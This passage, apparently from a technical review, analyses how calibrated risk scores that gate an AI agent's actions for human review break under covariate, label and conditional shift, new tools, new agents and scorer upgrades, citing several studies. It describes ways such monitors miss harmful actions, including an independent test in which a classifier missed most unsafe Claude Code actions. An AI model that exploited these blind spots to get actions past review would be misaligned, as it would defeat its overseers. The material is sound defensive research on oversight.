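For a Platt map, this means adding −2.35 to the intercept and leaving the slope alone. The pilot map had a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −2, so the new intercept is −4.35. A raw score of 0.9 now corresponds to a risk of 7% instead of 44%. The raw threshold for a risk of 0.02 was 0.086 and becomes:

σ((−3.89 + 4.35)/0.8) = σ(0.57) = 0.64

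If the company kept the old threshold, it would still review actions scored 0.20 and 0.40, whose corrected risks are 0.4% and 0.9%. Each review would cost 1 unit and prevent less than half a unit of harm.

Tasche notes that a version of this prior correction for logistic regression was known by 1979 and that banks often use it to adjust estimates of loan default. He also invents an example where it fails. The score has 17 grades, and the base rate is 1% in the source and 5% in the target, but no mixture of the source's positive and negative cases could produce the target's distribution of scores. The corrected probabilities then average 6% instead of 5%. The company can run the same check, since the corrected probabilities of its new actions should average out to the new base rate. If the difference is too large to be chance, either the shift isn't a pure label shift or the original map was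 wrong.

The pilot map fails this check on the month with a base rate of 1%. After a correction of −1.65, its probabilities add up to about 70 harmful actions instead of 100. The corrected threshold is 0.43, so the company would review only the 100 actions scored 0.90, at a total cost of 3,400. That is less than the 4,300 it would pay with the uncorrected map, but more than the lowest possible cost of 2,500. The correction falls short because label shift should leave the slope at 0.8, but the map fitted to that month had a slope of 1.17.

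### Estimating an unknown base rate

The company may not know its new base rate. If label shift holds, it can estimate the rate from the scores of new actions without any outcomes. The simplest way is to count flags. When a share π of actions are harmful, the share flagged is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). If 1,040 of 10,000 new actions are flagged:

π = (0.104 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.005

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves instead of a count of flags. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models when some data are missing, which here are the outcomes:

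1. Start with the source base rate.
2. Apply the prior correction to the source probability of every new action, using the current base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, take the result as the new base rate, and return to step 2 until it stops changing.

Suppose there are only two possible scores, and flagged actions have a source risk of 32.1% while unflagged ones have a source risk of 0.6%. With 1,040 flags, EM moves the estimated base rate from 5% to 3.9%, then 3.2%, then 2.7%, and the estimate eventually settles at 0.5%. With more than two scores, EM and flag counting can give different answers.

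Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class in the new data was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and flag counting 18.1%. At 20%, the estimates were closer (21.4% and 24.2%), but both methods still erred towards the training data's 50%. Correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy at a 10% share from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true share. Agent actions are likely to be harder, because the lowest share tested was 20 times the company's 0.5%. If the estimate were too high, the company would also review too many actions.

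Saerens and colleagues assume that the source probabilities are reasonably accurate, that the distribution of cases within each class doesn't change, and that the new data set is large enough. Later work is stricter about the first assumption. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) proves that, with unlimited data, EM's only solution is the true base rate if the source probabilities are calibrated and the classes have distinguishable score distributions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) finds that temperature scaling isn't enough to prepare the probabilities for EM, because it leaves average predictions that differ from the true class shares even before any shift. Platt scaling's intercept removes that error.

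When harm is rare, even small violations of the second assumption cause large errors in the estimated base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.5%, but the agent's harmless actions have become slightly more unusual and the scorer flags 11% of them instead of 10%. The share of flagged actions rises to 11.4%, and flag counting puts the base rate at 1.7%, more than three times the true rate. Even if the error rates are known exactly, an estimate of 0.5% from 10,000 new actions has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points from chance alone, so the data are compatible with a base rate anywhere from zero to about 1.2%.

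Saerens and colleagues recommend a likelihood-ratio test to avoid needless corrections. The test compares how well the old and new base rates explain the new data, and the company would correct its map only if the difference is significant. In their experiment, the test detected every changed share in all ten runs and never gave a false alarm when the share was still 50%. But it assumes label shift, so a change in the harmless actions could also produce a significant result.

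### Conditional shift

Suppose the company stops keeping a second copy of its backups. Deleting an old backup used to be reversible but may now be permanent. The agent proposes the same commands and the scorer gives them the same scores, but the share of harmful actions in the 0.20 group rises from 0.8% to 5%.

With a raw cut-off of 0.3, the company now lets 156 harmful actions through instead of 30. Its miss rate rises from 30% to 69%, and its monthly cost from 2,500 to 8,800. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would reduce the cost to 4,300, but the company can't tell that from the scores. Reviewers don't notice the problem either, because the harmful share of the actions they see is still 7%.

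Neither importance weighting nor EM helps here. The mix of actions is the same, so every importance weight is 1. The mix of scores is also the same, so with a correctly calibrated source map, EM returns the old base rate of 1%, although the true rate is now 2.3%.

The damage is easier to repair if the riskier actions still get higher scores. Tasche describes this milder case, known as posterior drift, in which the new risk is an increasing function of the old one. If the company has a sample of new outcomes, it can estimate that function by isotonic regression. If it has only a reliable figure for the new base rate, Tasche suggests also assuming that the scores rank cases as well as before. The base rate and the AUROC then give two equations for the slope and intercept of a new map. In his 17-grade example, maps fitted this way match the 5% base rate exactly or very nearly and keep the AUROC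 at about 0.80. The prior correction implies an AUROC of 0.93, which would mean the score had become much better at ranking.

Afrin and Shihab simulated all the shifts using records from 12 language models that had rated whether answers were correct. They set the chance of a correct answer at each score themselves, so they knew the right correction in every case. The table gives the average Brier score in the target.

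| Artificial shift | Platt scaling from the source | Estimated correction | Ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate, wrong curve shape | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Covariate, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the first row, low-scoring answers were correct 75% of the time and high-scoring answers 25%. Their version of Platt scaling cannot fit this pattern because it does not allow a negative slope. Most scores were high in the source and low in the target, so weighting made the map fit the low scores that were common in the target. Under the mild covariate shift, the ordinary map already fitted well across the scale, and weighting added nothing. Under label shift, EM achieved about a third of the possible gain. In the last row, the researchers reversed the relation between score and correctness, and weighting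 made no difference. These results show that the corrections work on shifts designed to suit them. A later section covers their results on real changes of domain.

### What scores without outcomes cannot show

The company has to decide which shift it faces before it can choose a correction. Moreo's rule of thumb is that covariate shift is typical when the features of a case cause its outcome, and label shift is typical when the outcome causes the features. A real agent's actions can include both patterns. An accidental deletion is closer to covariate shift, because the command causes the harm, while a planted instruction is closer to label shift, because the attacker's aim shapes the command.

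In the earlier example, where flags fell from 1,400 to 1,040, label shift and covariate shift both fit the unlabelled data perfectly but can imply very different risks. If the fall is a label shift, the base rate is 0.5% and a flagged action has a 4% risk. If it is a covariate shift that leaves the risk of flagged and unflagged actions unchanged, the base rate is 3.9% and a flagged action still has a 32% risk.

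Afrin and Shihab prove two general results about such ambiguity. One concerns the accuracy gap, which is the difference in the share of correct answers between source and target. For agent actions, the equivalent is the difference in base rates. A company might hope that its map still holds if the base rate hasn't changed.

To show that this hope is unfounded, they use a scorer with only two scores, 0.25 and 0.75, each given to half of the cases. In the source, the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the outcome occurs in half of all cases. Now consider two targets with the same scores:

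- In target A, nothing changes, and the calibration error is 0.
- In target B, the outcome occurs in 75% of cases scored 0.25 and in 25% of cases scored 0.75. It still occurs in half of all cases, but every score is off by 0.5, so the calibration error is 1/2.

The gap is zero for both targets, even though one map is perfect and the other is worse than a constant score of 0.5. A milder version of this could easily happen to the company. If it made deletions reversible and removed the spare servers that made restarts safe, the two changes could leave the base rate unchanged while making the map wrong for both deletions and restarts.

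A gap between the predicted and actual totals is still a useful warning. Afrin and Shihab also prove that calibration error is at least the difference between the average recalibrated score and the true share of harmful actions. The pilot map predicted 328 harmful actions in a month that had 100, so its calibration error was at least 2.28 percentage points. Matching totals would not show that the map is well calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

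The other result is that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration in the target using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Suppose all the target actions look identical and get the same score. In one possible world, 25% of them are harmful, and in another, 75%. The available data are the same in both worlds, so any method must return the same probability q in both, however much source data or unlabelled target data it has. Its error is |q − 0.25| in one world and |q − 0.75| in the other, so even the best choice, q = 0.5, is off by 0.25 in both.

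The same reasoning applies at the company's threshold. Suppose a backup deletion has a 0.5% risk if the second copy exists and a 5% risk if it doesn't. The company should let the deletion run in the first case and review it in the second. It can't tell which case it faces from the command or any analysis of the scores, but someone can find out by checking the backup system.

The corrections avoid these results because their assumptions rule out some of the possible worlds. Under covariate shift, an action that looks the same has the same risk as before, so we can use the source outcomes to tell whether that risk is 25% or 75%, provided the source contains such actions. Under label shift, a different base rate changes the mix of scores if harmful and harmless actions tend to score differently. All actions look identical in the second construction, so assuming label shift alone would not resolve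 it. A reliable estimate of the base rate would, but it would not resolve the first construction, where both targets have the same base rate. Assuming that higher scores still mean higher risk would exclude target B.

Using outcomes from the target requires none of these assumptions about the shift. In target B, where every score is off by 0.5, a few randomly chosen outcomes at each score would probably reveal the reversal.

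## How well do maps and thresholds carry over to new domains, tools and agents?

A company rarely knows which kind of shift it faces, so this section looks at studies in which researchers moved maps and thresholds between real settings. The researchers scored answers to questions, or an agent's chance of finishing a task, rather than the risk of single actions. Their results still show which changes tend to make a map inaccurate.

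### Moving a map between domains

Afrin and Shihab ran the most direct test. A small language model attempted 40 items in each of eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, questions about a passage, two kinds of yes/no question, summarisation, coding, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Language-model judges then rated how likely each answer was to be correct. They also saw a reference answer, which a risk scorer doesn't have.

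For each judge, the researchers fitted a map to 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another, the target domain. They kept the target's other 16 answers for methods that need labels from that domain. The main test covered eight judges and 56 ordered pairs of domains, for 448 transfers. Five more judges, and a repeat of the main test with answers from a different small model, brought the total to 1,176.

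The table covers the main transfers. The last column shows how often a map made the Brier score worse than leaving the scores alone.

| Map | Fitted to | Average Brier score | Worse than raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | One other domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
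| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the target | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the target | 0.243 | 9% |

Platt scaling carried over worse than temperature scaling, even though it is more flexible. The likely reason is its intercept, which matches the average score to the share of correct answers in the source, and that share can be very different in the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope also shrank almost to zero, so the map gave every answer nearly the same probability. If 90% of the source answers are correct, that probability is about 0.9. Using it for every answer in a target where only 20% are correct gives a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65, much worse than the average for the raw scores.

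Temperature scaling has no intercept, and with overconfident judges it mainly pulls extreme scores towards 0.5. A constant score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever a domain's share of correct answers, and the best method in the table averaged 0.243 with 16 labels. For these eight judges, using 16 labels was therefore only slightly better than rating every answer 0.5, which needs no labels.

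Labels from the target domain helped stronger judges more. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from another domain raised it to 0.317 and did worse than the raw scores in 55% of transfers. Platt scaling fitted to 16 target answers lowered it to 0.181, well below the score for always predicting 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial model in the study, showed the same pattern, with 0.232 raw, 0.284 with a map from another domain, and 0.180 with a map from the target. Better raw scores leave less for a map to fix, so a wrong intercept is more likely to make them worse overall. The researchers call this trend suggestive because the study included few larger judges and only one of them was commercial.

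The operations company can't expect as much from 16 labels, because the 16-label result depends on outcomes common enough to appear several times in a small sample. At a base rate of 1%, 16 random actions are all harmless 85% of the time. If all 16 also have raw scores below 0.5, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The fitted map then turns every score below 0.5 into almost 0 and every score above 0.5 into almost 1, so it is effectively a cut-off at 0.5.

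The evidence is also weaker than 1,176 independent transfers would provide, because the transfers reuse the same 320 items and 13 judges. The 95% interval is 18% to 48% for Platt scaling's 34%, and 0% to 24% for the 9%. The ranking of the methods is more certain than the exact figures. The researchers split the items in ten different ways, and in every split temperature scaling on target labels was the best method or tied for best, and did worse than the raw scores in at most 16% of transfers.

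Some labels are also doubtful. In summarisation, a small language model decided 65% of the labels, and a simple word-overlap rule agreed with the final labels on only 32.5% of the summaries. The researchers therefore treat summarisation and the misconception questions as secondary evidence.

### Why the standard corrections did not help

Importance weighting and the EM correction both worked on artificial shifts that met their assumptions. Neither improved matters on the real changes of domain.

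Afrin and Shihab computed importance weights using a classifier trained to tell source questions from target questions by their words and word pairs. The classifier usually separated them perfectly (median AUROC 1.0), because domains such as mathematics and coding share so little vocabulary that no source question resembled a target question. After capping and rescaling, the weights were nearly equal, and the weighted Platt map had the same average Brier score as the unweighted one, 0.362.

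This failure is easy to miss because the usual diagnostic, effective sample size, looked excellent. Its median was 23.9 out of 24, which normally means the weights add little noise, but here it meant they had no effect. A company that gives its agent a new tool should therefore check how well a classifier separates old actions from new ones. If it separates them almost perfectly, the old outcomes contain little information about the new actions, at least judging by the features the classifier uses.

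The EM correction used the target's 16 probe scores, without their labels, to estimate the share of correct answers, then shifted the Platt map to match. This raised the average Brier score to 0.437, worse than with no map. The correction did worse than the raw scores in 49% of the main transfers and 59% of those in the repeat. EM assumes label shift, but judges evidently score a wrong summary and a wrong arithmetic answer differently. Sixteen scores are also few for this kind of estimate.

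The researchers tested whether the accuracy gap between source and target could predict when a map would fail. Its correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 in the repeat. The Brier score of the raw scores on the 16 labelled target answers was a better predictor, including in the repeat. Both measures need labels from the target, and the researchers conclude that a user with so few labels should generally use them to fit a new map instead.

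They also built a formal test that can reject a map but cannot approve one. It takes the accuracy gap and subtracts the part that a change in the average score or an existing error in the source could explain, then a margin for chance. With 16 labels in each domain, the margin is about 2.7. No gap can exceed 1, so the test can never reject a map. With 1,024 labels, the margin is still 0.33, and the test rejected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10. The test is impractical for rare harm, because the company would need about 285,000 labelled actions from each setting to detect a change in the base rate from 1% to 3%.

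### Moving a threshold between domains

A threshold can fail even when a map improves the Brier score. In one part of the study, the researchers fitted Platt scaling on every domain except the one they applied it to, and the judges accepted any answer scoring at least 0.5. Leaving an answer undecided carried a penalty of 0.5. Without the map, the judges accepted 74% of answers, with an average penalty of 0.507. With it, many scores fell below 0.5, so the judges accepted only 37%, and the reported penalty rose to 0.728.

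That last figure seems too high. The paper doesn't give the cost of accepting a wrong answer, but a cut-off of 0.5 is the right choice if that cost is 1. At that cost, the average would have been at most 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.685, even if every accepted answer had been wrong. Either a wrong answer costs more than 1 or one of the figures is mistaken. The fall in acceptances doesn't depend on the costs, though, and it shows how much a map from other domains can change what a fixed cut-off does. If a map lowered risk scores in the same way, more actions would run without review.

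*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) moved thresholds between domains without fitting a map. Four small open models answered 50 questions in each of three domains, and six detection methods scored every answer for hallucinated (made-up or false) content. For each method, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it in all three. The table gives the average F1 for the six methods, with an extra row for flagging every answer.

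| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5% hallucinated) | Search queries (74%) | Misconceptions (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Search queries | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None, every answer flagged | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The matrix mostly reflects how common hallucinations are in each domain. Thresholds appear to carry over well between search queries and misconceptions and to fail completely on commonsense questions, but flagging every answer gives similar or better results. Cherif interprets the matrix similarly and concludes that no single threshold suits domains whose hallucination rates differ by a factor of 37.

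The company could easily make this mistake if it chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a safety test in which most actions are harmful. A threshold that flags nearly everything would get a high F1 on that test, but in ordinary use, where 1% of actions are harmful, it would send almost every action to review.

The study's results also suggest that a score can rank answers in opposite directions in different domains, which no choice of threshold can fix. One method uses a model trained to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Its scores tended to be higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on misconceptions (AUROC 0.62), but lower on search queries (AUROC 0.41). If this reversal is real, a threshold that helps in one domain does harm in the other. However, only 14 of the 200 answers about misconceptions were correct, so the 0.62 could be due to chance.

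### Errors that cancel within a domain

Guard models are closer to risk scorers in purpose, since they label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In a comparison of nine guard models presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, calibration varied with whether the prompts were attacks and which model had written the response. Those guard models are now old, but more recent work shows that good averages can conceal this kind of variation.

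In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) took a predictor of whether a model's answers are correct and recalibrated it separately for each topic. Among answers about computer security with a stated confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct, which looks almost perfectly calibrated. They then divided these answers by how the model had reasoned.

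| Model's written reasoning | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The two errors cancel because about 39% of the answers were in the first group. Suppose a new set of security questions is harder, and the model considers several answers 70% of the time. Then only 0.7 × 50.0 + 0.3 × 90.6 = 62% of the answers would be correct, while the average confidence would still be about 76%. The topic and the scores would look the same, but the map would be wrong. This example covers one topic and one narrow range of confidence, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

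The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which requires scores to match observed frequencies within each of several possibly overlapping groups. The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and score level where the error is largest after weighting by the number of cases affected. It replaces the score there with the observed frequency, then repeats the process until no large error remains. On four sets of questions, grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with grouping by topic alone. It also lowered the Brier score of a predictor of unsafe responses.

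Grouping by reasoning also improved calibration across topics, even though the method never used the topics. This suggests that some apparent differences between domains come from the kinds of case they contain. The company could group actions by details it already records, such as the tool and whether the action is reversible. But more groups mean fewer harmful actions in each, and two or three are too few to fit a separate map.

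### Changing the agent's tools

Tools can change both how often an agent is right and how confident it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one instructed to use a tool, and one trained to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics.

The table compares two of the model's three versions, one without tools and one trained to use them, on their average confidence in wrong answers. The averages include only questions that all three versions got wrong.

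| Test set | Tool | Correct, no tool | Correct, trained with tool | Confidence when wrong, no tool | Confidence when wrong, trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.890 |

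Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less so. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often stops with an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the researchers tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics. Overall calibration also depends on how often the answers are right, not only on confidence in the wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.528. The version without tools was right 15.5% of the time, and if it was about as confident in its other answers as in the wrong ones measured, its ECE was around 0.72. Search probably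 improved overall calibration there, since many more answers were correct. On HotpotQA, a similar estimate gives an ECE of about 0.67 without search, compared with a reported 0.699 with it, so calibration changed little.

By contrast, merely instructing the model to use code reduced its confidence in wrong answers on MATH-500 from 0.971 to 0.913, but reduced its share of correct answers much more, from 63.4% to 48.6%. The gap between confidence and accuracy may therefore have widened.

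A recalibration map depends on how often the agent is right at a given stated confidence. A separate part of the study shows that changing a tool can alter this greatly even when the task stays the same. The researchers trained search agents with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then gave them a live web search service. On a set of factual questions, the Qwen2.5-3B agent answered 34.8% correctly with the Wikipedia copy and 76.2% with web search. A map fitted to the first set of outcomes would give probabilities averaging about 35%. Unless the agent's stated confidence also changed a great deal, those probabilities would be around 40 percentage points too low after the switch, so even a better tool can invalidate a map.

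Xuan and colleagues also compared temperature scaling with their own method, which retrains the agent to state its confidence more accurately. The retrained agents were better calibrated, but the researchers fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to the outcomes. A fitted temperature might have done much better, so the results don't show that recalibration is too weak for agents that use tools.

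All these scores measure an agent's confidence in its own answers. A separate scorer that rates actions before they run may not become overconfident in the same way, but it could pick up some of the agent's confidence if its input includes the agent's explanations. The closest result on actions themselves comes from Ji and colleagues' independent test of Claude Code, where the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it checked, compared with 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's own evaluation. The two tests used different tasks and different definitions of unsafe actions, so tools alone can't explain the difference.

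Even after refitting, a single map can understate the risk of a new tool. Suppose the company's agent gets a tool that deletes cloud storage and uses it 200 times a month. The scorer gives all these deletions 0.20, and 12 of them (6%) are harmful. The agent's other 3,000 actions with that score include 24 harmful ones, so 36 of the 3,200 actions (1.1%) are harmful overall. That is still below the 2% threshold, so a refitted map would let every deletion run. With a separate map for the new tool, the company would review all 200 deletions at a cost of 200 and avoid a loss of 600.

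### A new agent under the same predictor

When a company replaces its agent but keeps its scorer, the same model scores both the old and new agents' actions. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested whether a predictor stays calibrated in a similar situation, using 4,989 public records of ten agents attempting 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

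The predictor is a set of decision trees, not a language model. It reads the agent's actions so far and the feedback they produced, and gives one probability that the run will succeed and another that it will fail. Platt scaling then adjusts both probabilities. Whoever runs the evaluation can save the cost of finishing a run by stopping it as soon as either probability reaches 0.95. Cao applied the predictor to each of the ten agents after training it on the other nine.

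The predictor predicted success early in 2,465 cases, with an average stated probability of 96.6%, and was right in 94.6% of them. It predicted failure in 357 cases, with an average stated probability of 96.1%, but was right in only 85.4% of them.

Gemini 3 Pro accounts for more than half of that second gap. All of its recorded runs succeeded, which probably reflects the public records more than the agent, so all 25 calls of failure for it were wrong. Without those calls, 91.9% of the remaining 332 were right, and the gap shrinks from about 11 percentage points to about 4. Cao excludes this agent when looking for large errors in single agents, because the correction for base rates doesn't work when no runs fail. That is reasonable, but a company that switches to a much better agent could see a milder form of the same error.

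Two agents could also seem to differ only because Cao had trained a different predictor for each. To rule this out, Cao trained one predictor on eight agents and applied it to the other two, repeating this for all 45 pairs. Before comparing the two agents, Cao adjusted the probabilities to each agent's true success rate, which a real user wouldn't know in advance. The typical difference between their calibration gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 that Cao had set beforehand as a sign of broad differences.

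This is good evidence that most of the agents behaved alike under one predictor, but weaker evidence that the predictor was well calibrated for them, because the difference between two agents with the same large error would be zero.

The predictor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini, and by about 0.11 when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted whichever other agent Cao left out, and also when Cao resampled the tasks or split them in half. The GPT-5 mini error was larger before the adjustment for success rates. The predictor forecast success for this agent 235 times, with an average stated probability of 97%, and was right 78% of the time. GPT-5 mini accounted for less than a tenth of all forecasts of success but about 39% of the wrong ones.

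A stricter threshold did not help. When Cao raised it from 0.90 to 0.975, the gap for GPT-5 mini grew from 0.11 to 0.17. Raising a threshold removes the less confident predictions, but it can't fix high-confidence predictions that are wrong about one agent.

Cao then repeated the audit on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using 29 models in the same agent software and predictors trained on the new data. Neither error reappeared, but the test had little chance of confirming them. The predictor made no calls of success for GPT-5 mini. It made 45 calls of failure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a gap of 0.06, but the 95% interval (−0.11 to 0.26) includes both zero and the original error. Across the 27 models with enough calls of failure, the typical gap was 0.01. Training on 28 other models instead of nine may have helped, though Cao didn't test that.

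Afrin and Shihab also replaced the small model that wrote the answers. Platt maps from other domains then did worse than the raw scores in 24% of transfers, down from 34%. But they fitted new maps to the new model's answers, so they did not test whether a map fitted to one model's answers works for another's.

A predictor that reads a model's internal activations may be less sensitive to such changes. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained one on a model's answers to mathematics problems. They report that its lead over other methods grew on factual questions, and that it carried over when training changed the model. That lead doesn't mean its probabilities were right in the new setting, and users of hosted models can't read the activations.

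Cao's predictor estimates whether a task will succeed, and its errors arose at stated probabilities near 1. The company's threshold is near 0, where underestimating risk by 14 percentage points would be an enormous error. Log-odds give a fairer comparison. For GPT-5 mini, the stated 96.9% and observed 78.3% have log-odds of 3.44 and 1.28, a difference of 2.16. If a risk map's output were too low by the same amount for a new agent, an action rated 0.02 would have a true risk of σ(−3.89 + 2.16) = 15%. The company would then let actions run at an expected loss of up to 7.5 units each, when a review costs 1. It could not infer from good results with the previous nine agents whether the tenth was an exception, so it would need outcomes from that agent.

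## What happens to a threshold when the scoring model is replaced by a newer version?

Suppose the company keeps its agent but upgrades the scorer, and the new version gives 0.25 to the 900 actions that used to score 0.40. All other scores stay the same. The cut-off of 0.3 now selects 100 actions for review instead of 1,000, and the monthly cost rises from 2,500 to 3,400. The company can reverse this increase by lowering the cut-off to 0.22.

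Other upgrades are harder to correct for. Zhang and Yang sort the possible changes into three classes. A change of origin moves the scores up or down but keeps their order. A change of order ranks some cases differently. A loss of resolution gives many different cases the same score.

### The three changes on five invented scores

Suppose the old version scored five actions from 0.10 to 0.90, and the company reviews everything above 0.3.

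| Action | Old score | New score, origin moved | New score, order changed | New score, resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reviewed above 0.3 | C, D, E | D, E | B, D, E | All five |

In the third column, the new version lowers the log-odds of every score by 1. A monotone map, which never reverses the order of two scores, corrects this completely by adding 1 back to the log-odds. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to σ(−0.85 − 1) = 0.14 has the same effect.

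In the fourth column, B and C have swapped scores. The five numbers are the same as before, so their average, spread and the number of reviews haven't changed, and a chart of the scores would look normal. But no threshold selects C, D and E without also selecting B, and a monotone map can't fix this because it keeps B above C.

A map can change the 0.40 in the last column to any other number, but all five actions get the same number, so the company can only review all of them or none.

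Zhang and Yang explain these classes with a simple model of a scorer. The scorer assesses a case on several criteria, multiplies each assessment by a weight, adds the results to a fixed offset, and passes the total through an increasing function. Changing the offset moves the origin of the scores, changing the weights changes the order of the cases, and making the function nearly flat reduces the resolution of the scores.

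When a new version changes the relative weights of the criteria, no function can convert every old score into the new one. Suppose the old version computes 2 × irreversibility + reach, and the new one computes irreversibility + 2 × reach. An action rated 1 on both criteria scores 3 under both versions. An action rated 0 for irreversibility and 3 for reach scores 3 under the old version but 6 under the new one. Any function of the old score would give both actions the same new score.

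A change of order may still be an improvement. If B is harmful and C is harmless, the new version ranks them correctly. The company can check this against its old records, because changing the scorer doesn't change the outcomes of past actions. It can re-score every labelled action with the new version and fit a new recalibration map to the same outcomes. This works when the scores' origin or order has changed. If the new scores have lost all resolution, the new map would give every action the base rate.

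### Three upgrades of open models

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of model versions on 348 machine-learning research proposals, adapted from conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and keep them, so the researchers could be sure that only the version changed.

They used 48 of the proposals as an anchor set, a set of cases with known labels kept for checking the scorer. The cases and labels never change, so a shift in anchor scores must come from the scorer, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out. Twelve anchors were clean, 12 had known flaws, and 24 were ordinary proposals. The table gives each shift as a number of standard deviations of the scores.

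| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. A small average shift in scores can also accompany a large change in which proposals are selected, although some of that change is noise. When the researchers scored the proposals twice with the same version of Qwen, 24% of the top 30% changed with the old version and 29% with the new one. The upgrade itself added only about 12 percentage points beyond this noise. Switching to a different model family changed between 40% and 77% of the selection, usually more than the upgrade did.

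Zhang and Yang class the Qwen upgrade as mainly a change of origin and the Gemma upgrade as a change of order. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.43 more lenient on the highest third. A single offset can't produce this pattern, though stretching the scale could in principle. The rankings are better evidence of a change of order, since they differed much more between the two versions than between two runs of either version. The new order was probably an improvement, because the new Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models.

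The new Mistral distinguished less finely between proposals than the old one, giving 93% of those outside the anchor set the same score. That figure is more informative than the 59% change in the selection, which is hard to interpret. At most 7% of proposals can score above the shared value, so the tie-breaking rule chooses most of the top 30%, and picking 30% at random would change 70% of the selection on average. Even without an upgrade, 38% of the old Mistral's top 30% changed on a second run. Another analysis in the same paper implies that the upgrade changed only about 34% of the selection.

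The new Mistral version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and listed more defects for flawed anchors than for clean ones, but its final scores barely varied. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, made no real difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94.

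The problem was also specific to research proposals. When the same two versions of Mistral reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new one used its scale normally, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient. Qwen showed no clear shift on code. If risk scorers behave similarly, a company that tests an upgrade on shell commands can't assume the result holds for database migrations.

### What a single map recovered

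The researchers then fitted a straight line, with a slope and an offset, to 24 anchors to predict the new scores from the old ones. They required this correction to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, and it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, the corrected scores were off by slightly more than before, in the opposite direction. For Gemma, the old version had given every anchor a score between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope, and the correction made the gap many times larger.

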